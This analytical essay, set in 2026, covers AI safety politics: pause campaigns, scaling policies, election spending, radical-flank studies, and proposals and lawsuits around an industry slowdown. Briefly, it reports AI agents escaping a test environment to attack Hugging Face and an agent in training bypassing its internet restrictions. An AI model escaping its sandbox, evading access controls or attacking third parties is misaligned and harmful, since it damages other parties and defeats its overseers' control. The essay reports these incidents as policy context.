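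PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, wants a worldwide halt "until we know how to do it safely and under democratic control". Its *Theory of Change* describes two routes to a halt, one through a treaty like those that banned blinding laser weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals, and the other through the chip supply chain. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips used to train AI, TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines from ASML, so PauseAI argues that any of these three companies could halt the whole industry.

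PauseAI's leaders think good arguments are not enough to bring about a pause. Da Rui and Fournes write in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that politicians who hear about the danger "face no political constituency that cares about existential risk". They say that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them at a conference in Brussels but asked for more public support. Her response fits their theory, although politicians can also ask for more public support as a polite way to avoid acting.

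Gradualists expect to achieve more by working with companies and governments as they are. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes Anthropic's race to the top as making safety "something on which AI companies compete". Key (2025) credits insiders with winning regulatory commitments and resources for safety work at the major labs, but warns that a change of government or a well-funded lobby could undo these gains.

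The two camps differ more in their aims than in their methods. MIRI's *Technical Governance* says the institute pursues a halt through discussions with policymakers, which is how many gradualists work too.

### The case for staying friends with the companies

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrated the dispute in a 2022 essay by imagining oil companies and environmentalists as one "fossil fuel community". They go to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg eventually gets bored of protesting and becomes a coal baron. He wrote that AI safety already worked like this, with people who thought AI might end the world founding AI companies and leading investment in them. This is the basis for the charge that insiders who are respected safety researchers make their company look responsible, and so make the race easier for recruits and politicians to accept.

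Alexander nevertheless favoured the alliance. He argued that a campaign to shame AI companies would do the most harm to those "most capable of feeling shame", which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He asked whether people would rather see OpenAI build superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. The companies also paid for safety teams and gave them access to the latest models. If safety advocates turned hostile, they might lose that access, and ordinary AI researchers might come to see them as Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

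He admitted that he had invented the dates and that others, such as 2030 and 2060, might change the answer. Suppose that a careful company has a 20-percentage-point better chance of building superintelligence safely than a careless one, and that each year of delay adds 2 points to everyone's chance because safety research improves. Holding back the careful company to get a four-year delay would then gain 8 points and lose 20. The delay would have to last more than ten years to justify the loss. If each year added 6 points, four years would be enough. Whether to shame OpenAI therefore depends on how much each year of delay improves the chance of safety and on how much more careful OpenAI is than Facebook.

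The argument is weaker against a treaty, which would bind Facebook and China too. Alexander thought an agreement with China sounded really hard. When he said so to AI policy specialists, they asked whether it was harder than making superintelligence safe, and he conceded the point.

Working from inside can also provoke opposition. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo (2024), then working at OpenAI, called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that increase its power, whatever its motives. His examples included raising large sums, seeking influence in governments and companies, and favouring, in jobs and grants, people who worry about AI. Outsiders can't easily tell whether people who do these things want to protect the world or control it, so they resist either way. The results Ngo listed included attacks on billionaire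 philanthropy, news stories that treat AI safety as a conspiracy, and a movement to speed up AI and release it openly.

He recommended informing the public and making sure that nobody, including the safety community, gains too much power. He also warned against treating it as one's job to "ensure" that AI goes well, because that leads to controlling other people, who push back, and their resistance makes control seem even more necessary. This advice favours open campaigning over quiet influence. But a later reviewer of the essay argued that any issue that becomes prominent in American politics also becomes partisan. If so, public campaigners would provoke a backlash too.

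### The pause letter of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The labs did not pause, and Elon Musk, who signed the letter, founded xAI the same year. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), did not sign because he thought the letter asked for too little.

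Researchers who study AI's present harms objected for a different reason. Nearly all the critics complained that such letters neglected those harms, according to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), and some pointed out that prominent signatories ran AI companies and could have paused on their own. But *Measuring the Machine* discusses two letters together, and the complaint about company bosses better fits the second, a May 2023 statement that compared the risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed that statement, which included no call for a pause.

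The public was more sympathetic. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reported a 2023 survey in which 49 per cent of respondents thought AI was developing too fast, 2.5 per cent thought it too slow, and 71 per cent supported regulation to slow it down. However, agreeing with a survey question takes little effort, and few of these people had organised to demand anything.

Amodei now wants to slow AI development, but in his September 2026 essay he writes that the idea "made little sense back then". He asks what anyone would have done with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so he compares studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He says researchers can learn far more from today's models.

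Da Rui and Fournes had already published an argument that can serve as a reply. They wrote that the capacity to turn a sudden opportunity into political change "has to exist before the window opens". On this view, the extra time was for building a movement, drafting treaties and training inspectors, all of which campaigners could do while the models were still weak.

Amodei is probably right about the research. A pause in 2023 would have given researchers six more months with models from which they could learn little. Lawmakers and campaigners can build institutions before models are powerful, although they have less reason to hurry then. Six months would still have been far too short to negotiate a treaty. The better criticism of gradualists is that they could have helped build those institutions after 2023 without a pause. Amodei's plan now depends on government help and international coordination,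 neither of which a company can arrange in a few months.

A demand can also go out of date. Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around a fixed amount of computing power, would be unworkable today. Specialists can revise their proposals when the technology changes, but he doubts that a popular movement can. PauseAI's history is some evidence against this view. In 2023 it wanted a moratorium on models more powerful than GPT-4, according to *Go Mobilize* (2023), a study of what AI campaigners could learn from protests against genetically modified crops. It now asks for a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, without naming a model. But PauseAI is still small, and a mass movement might find such a change much harder.

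### Scaling policies and a Californian bill

The two camps clashed again in the autumn of 2023, after Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, defended such policies in the essay *RSPs are pauses done right*. He argued that a company will more readily promise to stop when its models reach a defined level of danger than agree to stop today. Simeon Campos, who works on AI risk management, responded with *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. He objected that the policies left out basic steps, such as saying how much risk is acceptable, and might persuade governments that the companies had the problem under control.

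Anthropic's 2026 retreat from its promise supports the critics' doubts about voluntary policies. But supporters had also hoped that governments would turn the policies into law, and California has since partly done so.

California took two attempts to pass a safety law for the largest AI models. The first was SB 1047, a bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them if a model caused a disaster. The bill was co-sponsored by the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind the May 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

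OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government and that it might drive talent out of California. Anthropic asked for changes. Lawmakers then dropped a proposed new agency and most of the provision letting the state sue before any harm had occurred. Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, saying that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

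Organisations with the same professed aim had therefore given the governor conflicting advice. OpenAI opposed the bill, Anthropic said with some hesitation that signing was probably better, and others urged him to sign. OpenAI's reason could have been sincere, since a patchwork of state laws may be worse than one good national law. But Congress was not close to passing a comparable bill, so the practical choice was between a state law and no law. Two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, pointed out that Altman had called for regulation and was now opposing it. Anthropic's behaviour is harder to interpret. It won changes that made the bill weaker and cheaper to obey, but then gave qualified support to the bill, which would still have bound it.

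In 2025 Wiener succeeded with a milder law, the one now in force, and Anthropic endorsed it.

### Rival money in the 2026 elections

The disagreement over state and federal rules became part of the November 2026 congressional elections. Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates, backed opposing views of AI regulation.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
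|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter oversight of AI | Light federal rules that override state laws |
| Main backers | Anthropic and other AI safety advocates | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz |
| Spending on the midterms | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48 |
| Race for Alex Bores's seat | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

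NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports the spending and results. The success rates are a poor measure of either network's influence, because Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats. Bores's race is more revealing. Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, lost a Democratic primary on which the two networks spent a combined $23 million. Wiener won a seat in Congress with Public First's help.

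Anthropic gave half of the $80 million raised by Public First's main fund, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). The people who run OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies founded to make AI safe, were paying to defeat each other's candidates. Self-interest explains part of this. Andreessen and Horowitz invest in AI companies and would profit from lighter rules. Anthropic might gain if new rules hampered its rivals, but it would have to obey them too. Brockman's motives are less clear, especially since he backed out of giving another $25 million in September, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

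Campaign spending did not always match attitudes to AI. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that a committee linked to Public First spent more than $1.6 million to protect a sitting congresswoman, Valerie Foushee, from a progressive challenger. Campaigners for a halt could hardly regard Public First as an ally, since its largest known donor builds frontier AI. They also had far less to spend. PauseAI had run for three years on less than $600,000, a twenty-fifth of what Public First spent on Bores.

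There are some signs of the partisan divide that Ngo's reviewer expected. Public First had more success with Democrats than with Republicans, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. But Democrats did well almost everywhere that year, so the results can't show how much of that difference was due to AI.

### Extinction or electricity bills

Many voters who turned against AI companies in 2026 were angry about data centres. Democrats in Texas and Ohio campaigned on the issue and won. Groups that fear extinction from AI have to decide whether to recruit these voters, who may not share that fear.

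Some researchers think campaigners should start from everyday concerns. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) used survey data from five countries to argue that harms to jobs, relationships and mental health move people to act more than talk of extinction does. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial to measure how willing 3,467 British adults were to act on different AI harms. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay that recommends the trial, advises against opening with extinction. Neither the survey nor the trial can show what people will do, since it is easier to express willingness than to turn up at a protest.

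A broader coalition brings a different danger, because campaigners against data centres might win cheaper electricity, or get the buildings moved to another county, without slowing AI at all. PauseAI's leaders don't want to be associated with general hostility to AI, which they fear would make them look like Luddites. But Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that PauseAI's organising director spoke at a London protest in early 2026 whose organisers cited support from a group coordinating demonstrations against data centres that same weekend.

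### Do radicals hurt moderates?

Campaigners for gradual rules fear that people who demand a halt will make everyone who worries about AI look extreme. Researchers have tested this kind of claim in other movements, and they call the more extreme groups a radical flank.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two online experiments, one on animal rights with 1,116 participants and one on climate change with 1,656. Each participant read about one group and then about a second, moderate group, whose description never changed. The first group had either moderate aims, such as ending fossil fuel use within 15 years, or radical ones, such as ending it within one year. It also used either peaceful tactics, such as marches, or radical ones, such as damaging property and throwing stones at cars.

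The table shows the average support for the moderate group.

| What participants read about the other group | Animal rights (out of 7) | Climate (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate aims, peaceful tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Radical aims, peaceful tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Moderate aims, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical aims, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics by one group slightly increased support for the moderate group. Overall support for the moderates was 5.25 with radical tactics and 5.01 with peaceful ones in the first experiment, and 73.15 and 69.31 in the second, a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations in both. A randomly chosen participant who had read about radical tactics would support the moderates more strongly than one who had read about peaceful tactics about 54 per cent of the time. The moderates seemed less radical by comparison, so participants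 identified with them more. The radical group itself lost support. In the animal rights experiment, its support fell from 3.94 to 2.99 when its tactics were radical, and from 4.46 to 2.53 when its aims were.

PauseAI most closely matches the second row of the table, because it makes a radical demand but protests peacefully. Radical aims had no statistically detectable effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. These results therefore give little reason to think that a peaceful campaign for a halt makes gradualists either less or more popular.

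Other experiments had mixed results. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues asked 485 people about a protest over university catering in Britain and 455 about a movement against fracking in the United States. A radical flank increased support for the moderates in the first study, but in the second it only reduced support for the radicals. Willer and Feinberg also worked on six earlier experiments, described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, in which extreme protests made people identify less with the cause itself.

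Simpson and colleagues point out that their participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which made them more likely to contrast the two. In real politics, opponents can also try to convince the public that moderates and radicals are the same people. The experiments measured public opinion, whereas Alexander mainly worried about losing the goodwill of companies and AI researchers. A company might stop sharing its models with safety researchers after a hostile campaign, even if the public liked those researchers better than before.

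### Dividing the work

PauseAI's leaders see the different strategies as parts of one effort. They borrow a scheme from the activist Bill Moyer, who thought a lasting movement needs ordinary citizens who accept its concerns, organisers who bring them together, reformers who work inside institutions, and rebels who force the issue onto the agenda. PauseAI sees itself as an organiser and leaves most policy drafting to reformers. It counts MIRI as a reformer, although MIRI also wants a halt.

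Stop AI's founders started their own group because PauseAI would not let them take illegal direct action, according to PauseAI's account in Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. A Stop AI protester jumped on stage at a conference of effective altruists, many of whom work on AI safety, and called the chair of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust a murderer. Another shouted at an event with Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known scientists to warn about AI. Such attacks use up the time and goodwill of people already worried about AI and are unlikely to persuade anyone else.

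Two campaigns complement each other when one's success makes the other's easier. For example, a politician who has heard from hundreds of worried voters is more likely to act on an expert's briefing, whether the expert proposes a treaty or a modest reporting rule. Campaigns obstruct each other when both need something only one can have, such as the seat that Bores lost or the governor's signature on SB 1047.

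Public trust is harder for Anthropic and PauseAI to share. Anthropic's "race to the top" strategy works better if customers, recruits and politicians reward the most careful company. PauseAI has to persuade the same people that no company is careful enough, and the more it succeeds, the less Anthropic gains from being more careful than its rivals.

The camps also compete for individual researchers. Da Rui and Fournes consider resignations from frontier labs over safety concerns an important signal because the public notices them. Gradualists would usually prefer that these researchers stay, since their replacements may care less about safety. A researcher who wants to prevent a catastrophe therefore has to choose between leaving and staying, and either choice weakens one camp's plan.

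## The attempt at a joint AI slowdown in 2026

Researchers at AI companies can also press for change without resigning. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to help create ways to slow AI development across the industry. By December, the heads of the leading companies had publicly agreed that AI should advance more slowly, and OpenAI and Anthropic had each paused some of their work. But the companies never made a binding agreement to slow down together.

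### The employees' statement

The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. They thought companies might be close to automating AI research, after which AI could improve faster than people learned to understand or control it. Society might then need "the option to buy time". But they wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody had the technical means or the institutions to slow everyone at once.

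The signatories asked the government only to support an international effort to create those means, so people with different aims could sign. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented that no single actor was willing to stop and that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Dean Ball, another signatory, said in a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind only a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. They apparently expected automated research to speed AI up so much that even a restrained pace would exceed the present one.

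John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Worried researchers could only guess how many people at rival companies felt the same until July, when everyone could see who had signed and knew that their competitors could see it too. But a company can keep racing even if its employees are sincerely worried about a race.

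### Amodei's three steps

That same month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated, and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar, more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought it would be a mistake to blame OpenAI alone, since milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

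Amodei gave the attack as one of his two reasons for publishing *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. The other was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. By pacing he meant giving companies enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders enough time to confirm it, without halting training. Even an extra year or two before AI became critically powerful could greatly reduce the danger, he argued. He proposed three steps:

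1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators continuing, employee-like access. Anthropic committed itself to this whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

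A single company can take the first step by itself. The second requires competitors to agree, and the third requires rival states to.

Altman, Musk and Hassabis all endorsed the proposals that day. Altman wrote that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). This matched the only step that a company could take without the others. The four men did not announce a rate of progress, a starting date or a way to tell whether a company was keeping to the plan. Whiff could have solved his problem by telling Poof that he would push his button, but the chief executives had endorsed a slowdown without saying that they would begin one.

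### Pauses, an accord and a hotline

OpenAI had already paused some of its work. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it described holding back its largest planned training run until 28 August and pausing, for two weeks that month, the training that prepares its latest models for release. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman later said the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects and moved the engineers to security work.

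A second pause followed in September, when OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models while it worked on safety and security. An agent in training had bypassed the restrictions on its internet access, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI later said the pause had come at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

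OpenAI paused both times in response to failures in its own security. A company that cared only about profit might also stop to repair a system that had attacked another firm, so the pauses are weaker evidence of shared values than a delay without an incident would be. The pauses also did not depend on anything Anthropic or Google did.

On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. Amodei welcomed the channel as a hotline. It could help one government warn the other about an escaped AI system, or reassure it that an attack was an accident. But the two governments did not agree to limit AI development.

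On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord created no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). The White House was considering making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The commitments concern how carefully companies build AI, so a company could meet all of them without slowing down, except for the time the checks take.

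### Two proposals on one day

On 30 November Amodei published the second part of his essay, which called for legislation. A few hours later Altman and Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed shared industry standards.

Amodei wanted any federal law to contain at least five elements. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it, using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and a regulator could block dangerous ones. The law would make embedded evaluators compulsory. It would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. Companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

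The speed limit is the most original of these, and would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days after finishing a new frontier model before using it to help build the next one. An agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei compared the delay to "a control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that limits the chain reaction, as Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*.

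A fixed wait has little effect on slow development but a large effect on fast development. The table shows how many generations of AI would appear in a year if each model took a given number of days to build its successor and all work on the successor stopped during the wait. It includes a 14-day column because Anthropic has adopted a wait of that length for itself.

| Time to build the next model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
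|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

A 90-day wait between generations cuts the number of generations per year by 43 per cent if each takes 120 days, and by 90 per cent if each takes 10 days. The wait would allow only about four generations a year, however fast the models worked.

The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models could keep working during the wait. The rule would also limit the number of steps but not their size, so a company might save up its improvements for one large jump. Somebody would also have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one.

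Altman and Brockman worried instead that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned AI, one that reliably does what people intend, if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, which society could raise as safety methods and human abilities improved. They also wanted developers to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. To measure capability, they favoured perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests.

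| | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
|---|---|---|
| Main limit | How soon a new model may help build the next | How capable AI may become relative to people |
| Number | 60 to 90 days | None |
| Who would enforce it | The government, under a federal law | Not named |
| Thresholds that require better safeguards | Yes, by law | Yes, as a shared standard |
| Action already taken | Delayed training; adopted a 14-day wait | Paused training in September; decided to publish its perplexity progress |

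The two proposals' main limits address different dangers. A company could obey Amodei's waiting period and still build, after enough generations, a system that nobody understands. A fixed ceiling would not limit how fast companies reached it. The proposals do not conflict, and both include capability thresholds. An agreement could start with these thresholds, but the companies would first have to decide where they lie. Experiments on co-operation suggest that uncertainty about a danger point makes restraint much harder.

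OpenAI had once been more specific about enforcement. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested that developers might agree to limit the growth of AI capability to a certain rate per year, backed by a new organisation. They also expected the world would eventually need an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with power to inspect AI systems and restrict their use. In 2026, when models were much more powerful, Altman called the new proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

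Some people found even Amodei's plan too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wrote that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control" and pointed to a bill that he and Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Such a ban would set a permanent limit on AI's power, whereas Altman and Brockman wanted a limit that could rise.

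### What Anthropic's delay involved

In his November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a large body of data. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted to better protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. It also held back the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse.

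The company had moved dozens of engineers from building capabilities to safety, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). But smaller-scale research on future models continued, which Amodei acknowledged would make up for part of the delay.

He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led a rival by three months, a six-week delay would erase about half of that lead. He also said that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and six weeks is about a quarter of a six-month lead. The actual loss would be somewhat less, because the smaller research continued.

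Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. It also points out that Anthropic disclosed the delay before Amodei's essay, in an investor document filed on 26 October, which said the company had recently chosen to delay pretraining by more than a month. The post concludes that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because false statements in such a document carry legal risk. The early filing also weakens the suspicion that Amodei invented the delay for his essay, though it doesn't show what Anthropic lost by delaying.

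The 14-day rule has a similar limitation. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Safety work is exempt, and Anthropic decides what qualifies. A method for making an AI follow instructions more reliably, for example, could make it both safer and better at research.

Anthropic had accepted a longer delay earlier in the year. In October Amodei wrote that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost a significant part of its several-month lead. If that is right, Anthropic's longest known delay of 2026 began before the employees' statement and before any rival had agreed to slow down.

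### Why agreement did not become a joint slowdown

The companies could see one another's products but not whether their rivals had slowed down. OpenAI said in November that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards. Altman and Brockman wrote that without shared standards, more careful companies would be at a competitive disadvantage, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. A player in an assurance game reasons this way when it doubts that the other will hold back.

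Google gave them reason for doubt by releasing four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, Freedom Bunker reports, although Hassabis had endorsed Amodei's proposals in September. The exact number is uncertain because that account appears to be a republished news item on a minor website. Anthropic also kept releasing products, launching Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay and two more models on 9 November. *The Washington Post* had noticed the same pattern at OpenAI and Anthropic by early November, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

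Nobody had promised to stop releasing models, and a model that appeared in October may have finished most of its training before 12 September, so these releases do not prove that anyone broke a promise. But a competitor deciding whether to slow down sees the new product, loses customers to it and has no comparable evidence that its rival is holding back. Each company could therefore see its own releases as consistent with pacing and its rivals' releases as signs of racing.

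OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed at different times and for different reasons. OpenAI paused after security failures in August and September, while Anthropic postponed a training run due to start in November. Each pause delayed the company that made it and gave its competitors a chance to catch up. If both had stopped for the same six weeks, neither would have lost ground to the other, although both might have lost some to Google.

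Amodei's position on China made a wider agreement harder. He wanted to cooperate with China on safety while limiting its access to advanced chips. In November he backed three bills that would tighten export controls, including one to ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. OpenAI supported the same bills, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*.

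This makes sense as a way for American companies to slow down without losing their lead. If they are six months ahead, two 90-day waits could use up that lead, and slowing China would preserve it. To Beijing, however, the plan looks like a request to accept second place. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the state newspaper *China Daily* described it as a club with rules drafted before the guest list. Both governments could want to avoid a disaster and still disagree about who should be ahead in the meantime, so they don't share values in the strict sense.

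Amodei rejects a pause partly because he fears China, but he also cites the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. If Amodei said yes, evidence about his rivals might change his policy, but if he said no, he would still disagree with the campaigners for a halt even if a perfectly reliable treaty were available.

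Investors added pressure, though how much is hard to measure. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), by a blogger who regretted missing the chance to sign the employees' statement, expresses concern that competition and the need to justify large debts and valuations would keep the leading companies from slowing down. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81 billion. It had warned investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. As a public benefit corporation, it is allowed to weigh its mission against shareholders' returns, but it still needs investors' money to train models.

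Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This is only weak evidence that investors did not think the delay costly, because the shares were recovering from a fall the week before, many index funds had to buy them that day when a major index added the company, and investors had already known about a delay for a month. They might react differently if Anthropic fell clearly behind.

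President Trump was openly hostile to the idea. After the September essay, he called talk of AI taking over the world or destroying humanity "a HOAX". His administration could have brought the companies together and given them some legal protection, as Amodei had asked. Any law to slow AI would also need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses of Congress. The accord he signed later that month shows he would accept some oversight, but he did not ask the companies to slow down. According to The Business Times, the Democratic victories in November made safety legislation more likely. The new Congress would meet in January.

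### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics already suspected the companies' motives. In October 2025 David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, for instance by supporting requirements that only large firms can afford to meet. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported a Californian law that exempted smaller companies, and that it had no interest in harming start-ups because many were its customers.

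Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, repeated the accusation after the November essay. He argued that regulation aimed at companies with large legal teams would let the established ones write the rules and then shut out newcomers. He also complained that Amodei had explained how to align AI but not how to align the officials who would have the power to stop it.

An exemption for small firms addresses only part of this. It protects a start-up that builds products on existing models, but a start-up that wants to train a frontier model would have to pay the full cost of complying with the rules just as it became a threat to Anthropic.

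Other parts of Amodei's plan don't fit the charge well. Companies that want convenient regulation usually prefer one federal law that overrides stricter state laws and protects them from lawsuits. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and says that obeying it should not shield companies from liability. A waiting period could also hurt Anthropic if it applies only to models that advance the frontier, because it would delay the leader while others catch up. If it applies to everyone near the frontier, though, it tends to keep the leader ahead.

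Anthropic could still gain from rules that look strict but are easy to satisfy. Mowshowitz, who supports regulation, thinks a determined company could probably game any requirement for risk reports. He says Anthropic has already written one safety document to satisfy California's law and a separate one that it uses in practice. Whether the plan amounts to regulatory capture therefore depends mostly on details that Amodei has left open, such as who audits the reports and who judges whether they are good enough.

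### The antitrust problem

On 18 September, six days after the chief executives agreed with one another, four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, in a federal court in California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and want to represent other subscribers across the country. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they argue that subscribers get less for their money if the main competitors agree that AI should improve more slowly than it would under competition.

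American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, even if the agreements are unwritten or public. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the complaint as being about an agreement the companies made publicly. The plaintiffs say the coordination began with the employees' statement in July, and they quote its line about the pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories used that line to explain why they needed the government's help, and it is now part of a case against their employers.

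The plaintiffs object to companies acting together, which they call a "shortcut" that replaces each company's own responsibility. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself for safety. Nor do they object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or an exemption, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) also notes. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety. He professes the same fear as the defendants but draws the opposite conclusion about what to do. The plaintiffs and their lawyers may also be acting out of self-interest, since they could gain money if the suit succeeds.

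Most safety cooperation is easier to defend than a slowdown. Courts usually judge joint standards and research under the "rule of reason", which means they examine the actual effect on competition. Companies that share research on preventing accidents, warn one another about attacks or adopt a common safety test still compete to build the best product. A test may delay a release, but each company's delay depends on how quickly it passes.

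An agreement not to train a larger model before a certain date is different because its purpose is to hold back the product. It resembles an agreement between manufacturers to limit output, which courts often condemn without considering the reasons for it.

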